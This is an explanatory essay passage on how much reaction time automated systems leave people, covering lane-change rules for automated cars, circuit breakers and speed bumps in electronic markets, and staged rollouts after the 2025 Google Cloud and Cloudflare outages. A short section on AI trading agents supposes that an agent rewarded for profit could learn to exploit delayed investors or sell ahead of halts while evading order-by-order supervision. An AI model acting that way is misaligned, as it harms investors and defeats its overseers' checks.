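This amounts to a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 8.3 m/s, the automated car must cope with a vehicle that enters its lane about 9 m ahead, if that vehicle then holds its speed. When the automated car cuts in itself, it must leave 43 or 51 m. The regulation thus sets one standard for the automated car's reactions and another for those of the people around it.

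The same test now applies to driver-assistance systems under UN Regulation 171. The regulation normally requires three seconds of indicating, and allows a shorter signal only if it complies with national traffic rules and still gives others sufficient notice. After a lane change, if the vehicle behind has too little following time, the system must not brake harder for at least two seconds, unless it needs to respond to the road, to other traffic or to an imminent collision. Without this limit, a car could leave a legal gap and then brake, taking away most of the time the gap gave the driver behind to react.

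### Merging and crossing

At a junction, the approaching vehicle may have to stop completely, so the same reaction time requires a much longer gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles serving a defined area and lorries running between fixed hubs. For merging and crossing, its Annex III assumes that traffic with priority reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². These figures come from the 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

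The regulation defines time to collision for a crossing as the vehicle's distance to the other's line of travel, divided by its own speed. Suppose an automated shuttle wants to cross a road on which a car is approaching at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The car covers 20.8 m during the 1.5 seconds and another 32.2 m while braking to a stop, so its driver needs 53 m. In terms of time to collision:

time needed = 1.5 s + speed ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) = 3.8 s

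This is the same calculation as in the earlier example of a car catching up with another, except that the driver now has to stop completely. With 0.4 seconds to react instead of 1.5, the distance would be only 38 m. At 70 km/h and with 1.5 seconds, it would be 92 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

If the shuttle pulls out when the car is 53 m away and then stalls across the lane, even a distracted driver who takes 2.4 seconds to react can stop by braking at 4.9 m/s², which is hard but feasible on a dry road. But the car gets closer as the shuttle crosses, so a later stall leaves the driver less time. If the shuttle needs four seconds to clear the lane and its designers want the driver to be able to stop throughout, it must set off when the car is at least 7.8 seconds away, or about 109 m.

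Merging needs less room because the approaching driver only has to slow to the shuttle's speed. If the shuttle joins the road at 20 km/h, a driver doing 50 km/h gains 12.5 m on it in the 1.5 seconds before she brakes and another 11.6 m while braking. She needs about 24 m to avoid hitting it, plus whatever gap should remain afterwards. If the shuttle accelerates promptly, she needs even less.

The longer reaction time suits junctions better than 0.4 seconds would. A vehicle waiting at a side road looks much the same until it pulls out, so the approaching driver may not get the kind of warning that a car gives when it drifts towards a lane marking.

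### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

All these tests assume that the vehicle entering the lane travels at a predictable speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that instead require an automated car to be ready for that vehicle to brake hard. The rules are written as mathematics so that engineers can prove that a car obeying them will not cause a crash, though it may still be in a crash that someone else causes.

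The best-known rule sets the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

minimum gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind has a reaction time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most b₂. The first three terms give the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the car ahead covers before stopping. A negative result counts as zero.

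Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, a is 2 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². With a reaction time of one second, the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows how this distance changes with the reaction time.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance of the car behind | Braking distance of the car ahead | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 55.1 m | 25 m | 40.4 m |
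| 1.0 s | 21.0 m | 60.5 m | 25 m | 56.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 32.3 m | 66.1 m | 25 m | 73.4 m |

In lane changes, a situation is dangerous under RSS only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which distance became too short last. Two cars side by side in separate lanes are too close lengthwise but safe because of the sideways space between them. If one moves over and the sideways distance also becomes too short, the required response is to stop the sideways movement. A car may therefore cut in only if the lengthwise gap is already long enough for the driver behind. Under RSS, right of way is also given, not taken, so a car with priority must still brake if it detects that another driver will not stop.

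The formula uses the reaction time of the car behind. When an automated car follows someone, its developer can use the car's own reaction time of half a second, which gives a gap of 40.4 m. When it cuts in front of a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react, the gap should be 73.4 m. Using half a second in both cases would leave that person 33 m too little.

RSS requires a much larger gap than UN Regulation 157. When two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s, the regulation requires 20 m, the distance they cover in one second, while RSS with a one-second reaction time requires 56.5 m. The difference matters if the first car changes lanes and then immediately brakes at 8 m/s². A driver 20 m behind who reacts in one second and brakes equally hard would stop just as the cars touched, and with weaker brakes she would hit the car in front.

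One objection to RSS is that such distances are impractical. If 4.5 m cars kept 56.5 m apart at 20 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour. At 40.4 m apart, it would carry about 1,600. In busy traffic, other drivers would also move into the longer gaps, and the automated car would have to drop back each time.

Another objection, raised in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), is that the formula's result depends on slopes, bends, road surfaces and the condition of each vehicle. The paper found that allowing for the worst case may greatly restrict what a car can do, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety, especially if conditions change during braking. If a wet road halves both cars' braking in the example, the minimum gap rises from 56.5 to 92 m. An automated car can estimate its own grip but cannot directly check the tyres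 of the car behind.

The assumed braking rates can affect the gap more than the reaction time does. If both cars in the example could brake at 8 m/s², the gap for a one-second reaction would fall from 56.5 to about 26 m, a larger reduction than halving the reaction time would give. The RSS proof of safety therefore holds only if the assumed braking rates are correct.

### A general duty in draft Regulation 185

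The newest UN rules for automated vehicles rely much less on formulas. Draft UN Regulation 185, which the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft depends more on manufacturers' safety management, a documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

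Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft deals with unreasonable disruption of traffic. Read strictly, it could stop an automated car from doing things every driver does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes guidance that the UK proposed in April 2026 to prevent this. The guidance would clarify that the requirement allows normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, even where other road users may technically have to adapt their speed.

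Like the Vienna Convention, the UK's approach allows drivers to affect each other up to a limit. The Convention sets the limit at abrupt changes, whereas the UK's term, "unreasonable", leaves more to judgement. Slowing for a red light and joining a motorway at half the speed of the traffic both make other drivers adapt, but only the second is likely to leave them too little time to react.

The draft is not yet law. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the underlying agreement, which have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. A country that objects, or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation, will not be bound by it on that date. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March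 2027 for the possible adoption of the document explaining how to interpret the requirements. Manufacturers could therefore face the duty for some weeks before the official guidance exists.

Anyone can check a numerical rule before a car goes on sale. An engineer can program the 43 m gap, an inspector can test it on a track, and both should agree on whether the car complies. But the rule covers only the situation it was written for. The lane-change tests cover one approaching vehicle at a time and leave out the driver behind it, who may have to brake harder. They also apply to each manoeuvre separately, so five automated cars in a row could each make the same driver brake at 2.9 m/s² and all pass.

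A general duty not to disrupt traffic can cover such cases, along with ones that no formula anticipates. An automated taxi that stops in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on may give everyone behind it plenty of time to brake and still block the road for an hour. But this duty does not fully replace a rule about reaction time. If a car pulls out so late that another driver barely avoids it, but traffic flows on as before, inspectors who assess disruption only by delays and queues would miss it.

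A duty to keep overall risk low can fail to protect other drivers' time to react. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar conditions, counting occupants and other road users together. An automated vehicle that rarely crashes through its own mistakes could meet that standard while leaving the drivers around it less time to respond than a human driver would.

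Regulation 157 combines the two kinds of rule. It forbids a lane change that forces an approaching vehicle to "unreasonably decelerate", and it defines that phrase using 3 m/s² and the reaction times where traffic law is no more specific. Under Regulation 185, manufacturers could similarly state in their safety case how much time the vehicle leaves others and which drivers that figure covers. Monitoring on the road could then measure how often drivers behind the vehicle brake harder than the manufacturer predicted.

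## Delays and halts in electronic markets

Market regulators have difficulty seeing the combined effect of many orders when they examine each one separately. On most electronic exchanges, a central computer keeps a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, and matches them by price and then by time of arrival. Anyone may sell a large amount, resell what they bought a second ago or withdraw an offer. When thousands of programs do these things within seconds, prices can move before slower traders have time to change their own orders.

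### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report's timeline and adds data on individual trading accounts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the report's other findings.

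At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company had taken five hours to complete an earlier sale of at least that size. This time its algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule made the fund sell faster when others traded more. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. For example, if 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then resold the same contracts to each other until the volume reached 30,000 in a minute, the algorithm would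 sell 2,700 in the minute after that.

| Time (p.m.) | E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading |
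| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's algorithm stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its earlier level |

By the time of the pause, outstanding offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, from $6 billion that morning.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash of 6 May but made it worse. They compared 16 high-frequency accounts with 179 slower market makers, traders who buy and sell continually while holding little themselves. On the three days before the crash, the high-frequency accounts bought within seconds when the price rose and sold when it fell. The market makers did the opposite, so they tended to buy contracts that were already losing value. The high-frequency accounts managed their holdings in much the same way during the crash. Their trading cost slower traders a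 little on ordinary days, but it did far more damage on 6 May, when few buyers remained.

According to the official report, the five-second pause gave traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset, and buying interest increased afterwards. One episode can't show how much of the recovery the pause caused, because the low price was itself attracting buyers.

Five seconds is a long time for a program but barely enough for a person to take in what has happened. In the market for individual shares, where a separate crisis began at about 2:45, people needed much longer. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically. Before restarting them, staff had to work out whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether exchanges would cancel some of its trades. Meanwhile, there were almost no buyers, and some shares traded for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took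 place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' 2:40 levels.

The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, so trades became final at the end of the day instead of when they were made. They let many other trades at badly depressed prices stand. Traders told the regulators that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled also affected their willingness to offer to buy.

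### A market maker's outdated quote

Much smaller races happen all day. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, and public news then raises their value to £10.05. She needs 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cancel her offer, but another firm's order to buy can arrive in 90. Her reaction margin is minus 10 microseconds, so she loses £40.

Matching the other firm's speed would give her only limited protection. If five equally fast firms try to buy while she tries to cancel her offer, she comes first only one time in six, so the news costs her £33 on average. To recover that, she has to charge all her customers slightly more by widening her spread, the gap between the prices at which she buys and sells.

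Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often traders race to buy, sell or cancel first. Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they do not show who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100 index, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers let it through first.

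The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 per cent of them, largely at the expense of other firms. The winners' profits equalled 0.53 hundredths of a per cent of the value of all other trading, while the average spread was just over 3 hundredths of a per cent. From the ratio of the two, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending such races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide in shares alone. They counted the races directly, but they calculated the saving for a market design that London did not use and extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange.

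### Halts and price bands

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began a trial in which they paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes how price bands replaced that trial. Under the current "limit up/limit down" plan, the band for most large companies' shares extends 5 per cent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $25, nobody may trade below $23.75 or above $26.25.

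When the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second period begins. If buyers take all the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within that time, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five. The 15 seconds are enough for trading programs to respond to a temporary shortage of buyers, while the longer pause also gives people time to respond.

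Because the average moves with the price, the bands limit how fast a share can fall more than how far. A share that falls 1.5 per cent a minute will stay inside its band, even though it will have lost 14 per cent after ten minutes. A seller can avoid a pause by selling at that pace, but other traders then have ten minutes to respond.

Market-wide halts depend on the size of the fall, so they apply even if the market has slid slowly and everyone has had hours to react. Under the US thresholds given in Sidley Austin's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), falls of 7 and 13 per cent each stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. None of these halts was triggered in the 2010 crash, but Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) reports four at the 7 per cent level by 23 March 2020, as the pandemic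 spread.

A halt protects people who need time to think, but it also stops people who have already decided to sell. If these sellers expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it and so trigger it, which economists call the "magnet effect". China's rules of January 2016 gave sellers a strong reason to hurry. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a 5 per cent fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. After the first pause, a further drop of two percentage points was enough to stop anyone from selling for the rest of the day. The market fell 7 per cent on Monday and Thursday of the same week, and the regulator then suspended the rule, saying it had done more harm than good.

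Researchers disagree about whether China's halts drew prices down. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no such "magnet effect" between the two thresholds. The rule lasted only four days, so both studies had little data. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a more general result with a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as a market nears a halt, and their analysis of trading data supports this prediction.

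There is better evidence on pauses in single shares, though two careful studies reach opposite conclusions about volatility. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) compared 1,513 pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014 with similar price moves from before the pause rule existed. During pauses, traders placed orders against the trend and prices moved towards a new stable level. But volatility was higher before the pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, and spreads widened.

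Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. Shares that pause are usually volatile already, so comparing them with other shares makes pauses look harmful. Tokyo's price limits, which trigger the pauses, are set in yen, so a share can reach its limit after a move of 1.5 per cent or only after one of 3 per cent, depending on its price level. This difference has little to do with the company, so Kasahara and Yamada used it to isolate the effect of pauses. They estimate that a pause cuts volatility over the next half hour by about 31 per cent and narrows spreads.

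Many traders used the time to submit new orders against the initial price move, at prices good enough to push it back. About 14 per cent of the move had reversed when trading began. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

The two results may both be right. Traders in Tokyo already expected pauses, so the study measures the effect of one more pause and leaves out any rush that the rule itself causes. Most of the Tokyo pauses also happened at the morning opening, before continuous trading had begun. The Nasdaq comparison includes the effect of expecting a pause, but it may also include the effects of other market changes between the two periods.

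Tokyo's pauses also vary in length. A pause ends as soon as enough opposing orders bring the price back within its limit. Until then, the exchange widens the limit every three minutes. The median pause lasts three minutes, and larger imbalances lead to longer ones. Traders therefore get more time when they need it, whereas a fixed five-minute pause can be too long for a minor imbalance and too short for a serious one.

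### Minimum resting times

Under a minimum resting time, traders cannot cancel an offer until it has been available for a set period, such as half a second. This protects slower buyers and sellers, whose orders otherwise arrive after the price on their screens has gone. Half a second is long enough for a distant computer to respond, but rarely for a person.

The same rule prevents the market maker from reacting quickly. Suppose she posts her offer of £10.01 a tenth of a second before the news arrives. She must leave it in place for another 0.4 seconds, while a competitor needs only 90 microseconds to buy. She loses every such race, instead of five in six against equally fast rivals, and will probably widen her spread to compensate.

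She can also comply while offering little, by posting very small amounts, keeping her prices far from the market, or not quoting whenever news is likely. An offer that people can rely on may be worth a slightly worse price to an investor who trades rarely, but whoever sells to that investor still has to cover the losses. Aquilina and colleagues' count of races suggests that those losses could be large, though they did not test a resting time.

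### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that a trading venue imposes on incoming orders. If it delays every message equally, the market maker still loses the race, because her cancellation still arrives 10 microseconds late. The delay protects her only if something, such as her cancellation, can bypass it.

The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds while its own software updates certain offers. Markets Media's *Appeals court denies Citadel's petition against IEX Options* quotes the court's explanation that the software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of step and then speeds up the updating. If a competitor's order would normally take 90 microseconds to arrive, the delay raises that to 440. If the exchange can reprice the market maker's offer within 100 microseconds, the order then arrives at least 340 microseconds after the repricing, instead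 of up to 10 microseconds before it. A competitor could still beat the delay by predicting the price change and sending an order more than 340 microseconds before the news arrives.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, has used a longer delay, which Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics* describes as a random 1 to 3 milliseconds on almost all orders. The exchange exempted a type of order that can only add an offer and never accept someone else's. Fast market makers used these orders to post offers that they could withdraw without waiting.

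This arrangement let fast market makers exploit investors who split their orders. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and sends an order for 1,000 to each of three exchanges, including Alpha. The other two orders trade at once. A fast market maker sees those trades and cancels its offer on Alpha while the third order is still waiting. Markets Media's *TMX Group biggest enabler predatory HFT behaviour Canada* calls this "fading" a quote. The speed bump delays the investor's order, so the market maker has time to react and the investor loses the chance to trade at the displayed price.

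*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that Alpha's delay raised profits for fast market makers on the exchange at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole. The 2016 version reports higher costs across all Canadian exchanges for traders who accept displayed offers. However, *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence mixed, because other research on Alpha found no direct effect on spreads. A Canadian regulator's review was favourable, according to Markets Media's *IIROC finds speed bumps healthy markets*. Alpha changed its fees at about the same time as it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect hard to isolate.

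Chen and colleagues found costs for people who weren't trading on Alpha, so the defence that nobody has to trade there doesn't answer them. A better response was to replace the random delay with a fixed one, as Alpha later did. A fixed delay lets a broker send the Alpha part of an order slightly early, so that all the parts arrive together. In its own comparison over a few months of 2023, TSX reported that the average "hit rate" rose from 75 to 87 per cent for institutions' orders and from 86 to 91 per cent for retail investors' orders.

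The trading firm Citadel Securities sued after the SEC approved IEX's plan to use its system for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Citadel's lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). A US court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the court held that substantial evidence supported the SEC's view that these races harm the options market and that IEX's software targets them accurately.

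Every effective speed bump favours someone, since its purpose is to let one message overtake another. IEX's version is easier to defend than Alpha's original one because it acts when prices elsewhere have already changed, whereas Alpha's let fast firms withdraw quotes from investors who had only placed a large order. The court's ruling concerned the SEC's reasons for approving the exchange, so it does not indicate how the delay will affect spreads in options.

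### Frequent batch auctions

Under continuous trading, the exchange handles messages one at a time, so someone always comes first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed collecting orders for a short period and then matching them all at once. The first version suggested an auction every second, and the journal version gives every tenth of a second as an example. Traders cannot see one another's orders during the interval. The exchange then finds the single price at which supply meets demand, and all trades happen at that price.

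Suppose the exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second, and the news about the £10.01 offer arrives 40 milliseconds after the last one. The market maker has 60 milliseconds to cancel and needs 0.1, so her margin is 59.9 milliseconds. The competitor's lead of 10 microseconds is useless unless the news arrives so late that his order makes the auction and her cancellation doesn't. For news that arrives at a random moment, the chance of this is:

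chance = difference in speed ÷ length of the interval

| Interval between auctions | Chance that a lead of 10 microseconds matters |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1 in 100 |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 second | 1 in 100,000 |

Even if she fails to cancel in time, she may lose little. When five firms want her 1,000 shares, a bid of £10.02 loses to one of £10.03, and competition pushes the price towards £10.05. She receives the resulting price, even though she offered to sell for £10.01. Under continuous trading, the fastest of the five would have bought the shares for £10.01.

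A trader who tries to game the auction by waiting until the last moment for the latest news would rarely gain an advantage over someone only slightly slower, as the table shows. With 100-millisecond intervals, however, a trader who is 50 milliseconds slower would still be at a serious disadvantage. Sealed orders also prevent traders from displaying a large order to mislead others and cancelling it just before the auction.

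Critics can object that investors cannot trade at once, and that prices on other exchanges keep moving while they wait. A tenth of a second matters little to a person buying shares, but it may matter to a firm that needs to complete two linked trades together. If only one exchange adopted auctions, it might therefore lose business to rivals that trade continuously. Budish and colleagues reply that market makers who lose less to faster firms can offer better prices and larger amounts. The 17 per cent saving that Aquilina and colleagues calculate indicates the scale of the benefit, but it was not measured on an exchange that made the change.

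In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argue that larger standing offers would make small flash crashes less likely. Auctions alone might have helped less on 6 May 2010, when the E-mini fell for about 13 minutes, long enough for some 8,000 auctions at ten a second. The auctions would have stopped fast traders from racing each other, but the fund would still have been selling far more than others wanted to buy, and people would still have needed minutes to decide what to do.

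### AI trading agents

The London data are from 2015 and the Tokyo data end in 2021, so the studies describe conventional trading programs. The effects AI agents would have mostly need to be inferred from how those programs behaved.

An agent built on a large language model may need several seconds to read a headline and choose a trade, so it would lose any race decided by a few microseconds. Firms are therefore more likely to have agents choose strategies or write code, and leave placing orders to faster programs. That could prevent some mistakes. For example, an agent supervising the fund's sale in 2010 might have noticed the price collapsing and stopped the algorithm, which had no instruction to consider the price.

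But the orders would then move much faster than the agent meant to correct them. If the agent needs eight seconds to reassess, a five-second pause ends before it has finished, and 80 tenth-of-a-second auctions take place while it works. A person supervising the agent needs longer still. The five-minute pause for single shares leaves enough time for the agent and perhaps for the person.

The official report on the 2010 crash warned that one firm withdrawing from the market may do little harm, but that many withdrawing at once can cause a crisis. Firms that rely on the same few AI models could all withdraw at the same moment in response to the same news, even if withdrawing is prudent for each firm individually.

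An agent rewarded for profit might also learn, without being told to, to withdraw offers from delayed investors or to sell just before a halt. Each order would still look lawful to a supervisor who checked orders one at a time. To detect the pattern, the exchange would have to examine sequences of orders across firms, including failed attempts, which Aquilina and colleagues needed to identify the races.

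## Staged changes and waiting periods in infrastructure

Exchanges halt trading after prices have moved, but companies that run large computer networks can add a delay earlier, by applying a change to a few machines and waiting before extending it to the rest. If they skip this step, their systems can copy an authorised change worldwide before any engineer knows it is faulty. In 2025 this happened to Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, and to Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites.

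### Two outages in 2025

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to its cloud services is within the customer's quota. Google released the code region by region, according to its incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the code had a faulty part that ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release, so every region appeared healthy.

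At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks and crashed in every region. According to Google's account, quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They needed about 25 minutes to get their "red button" for turning off the faulty part ready, and until minute 40 to apply it everywhere. The time available had been a few seconds, so the reaction margin was about minus 40 minutes.

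Customers had less information, since Google didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Most regions recovered within two hours, but Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* reports that the us-central1 region took longer because a database was overloaded.

Cloudflare's outage began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. A program used that database to build a file for distinguishing bots from people, and it sent a fresh copy to the whole network every five minutes. The permissions change produced duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The traffic-routing software had a limit of 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded it.

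An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic started to fail, but engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually across its database machines, so the program produced a bad file only when it used a changed machine. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, also happened to fail at the time. Making the change gradually did not limit the failure, because each bad file still went to the whole network, and it made the fault harder to diagnose.

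| | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Worldwide within seconds | Whole network, with a new file every five minutes |
| Investigation starts | Within 2 minutes | After 4 minutes |
| Cause known | Within 10 minutes | After about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Main fix in place | After 40 minutes | After about 3 hours |

Most Cloudflare customers could not log in during the outage, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. They could see that their websites were down but could not easily change their Cloudflare settings in response.

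Google promised to roll out global data in stages, with enough time to detect problems, and to keep new features in critical software off by default. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' input, and to add more switches for turning features off quickly. Its initial list of promises did not include releasing these files in stages.

### Staged rollout step by step

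A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and waits before extending it. The operator can write it as an algorithm:

1. Choose a small first group, such as 1 per cent of users, that resembles the rest.
2. Apply the change to that group and keep the previous version ready.
3. Watch the group for a set observation period and compare it with everyone else.
4. If errors exceed a limit chosen beforehand, stop and restore the previous version.
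5. Otherwise extend the change to a larger group and repeat from step 3 until everyone has it.

The benefit is easy to calculate if operators can reverse the change as soon as they detect a fault:

exposure = number of users with the change × time until detection

Suppose a service has 10 million users and a fault takes 20 minutes to detect. Releasing a faulty change to all users at once causes 200 million user-minutes of exposure, while limiting it to 1 per cent of users reduces this to 2 million.

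This holds only if the observation period is at least as long as the detection time. Suppose an operator extends the change every five minutes, from 1 to 10, 50 and then 100 per cent of users. If the fault still takes 20 minutes to detect, it has reached everyone by then, and the total exposure is about 80 million user-minutes. Despite its stages, the rollout avoids only 60 per cent of the exposure, instead of 99 per cent.

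A smaller first group limits the harm but also makes faults harder to see. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails and a faulty change doubles that rate. A group that sends 10,000 requests an hour will have about 20 failures instead of 10, which is enough to stand out from ordinary variation. A group one tenth the size will have two instead of one, and the operator would have to watch it for ten hours to get equally clear evidence.

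The stopping rule must also measure the right thing. Some Cloudflare customers were on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash when it received the bad file. Instead, the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could turn away real people. An operator who watched only for crashes would have kept rolling out the change.

Google's engineers did release the code in stages, but they had not put the quota checks behind a "feature flag", a setting that turns on a new function separately from installing its code. A flag would have let them activate the checks region by region, starting with Google's own projects. According to Google, this would have caught the fault before it reached customers.

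Staging also limits how often an operator can make changes. If an AI agent releases a change every five minutes and each change needs 20 minutes of observation, four are always under observation at once. When errors rise, the engineers have to work out which of the four to reverse. They could make the agent wait, or give each change its own group of users.

### The loss of 1,500 MW in Virginia

Protective equipment can spread a disturbance across a power grid faster than any operator can respond. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a part failed on a 230 kV transmission line in Virginia. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. There were six faults in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation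 (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. The equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, as designed, but each one briefly cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres have batteries that take over during such a dip, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

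Supply exceeded the remaining demand, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither increase was dangerous, but the operators had not expected the loss of demand. Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for a similar loss of demand.

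NERC's standards applied to utilities and power stations, so they did not require the data centres to stay connected. The review could only raise the question of whether large users should also have to register with NERC. Each data centre had a good reason to disconnect, since a few minutes on batteries would do it almost no harm and a crash could do a great deal. The danger came from their combined effect, as it does when trading firms all withdraw at once.

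In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia blames the disconnections on a lack of coordination between the utility's reconnection attempts and the data centres' dip counters. NERC's timings support his explanation, since no more than four dips fell within any one minute and counters set to five would not have disconnected anything. Savalia wants utilities to publish their reconnection sequences so that data centres can choose suitable settings. He concedes that some existing equipment cannot stay connected during dips, and that doing so lets disturbances reach further into a building.

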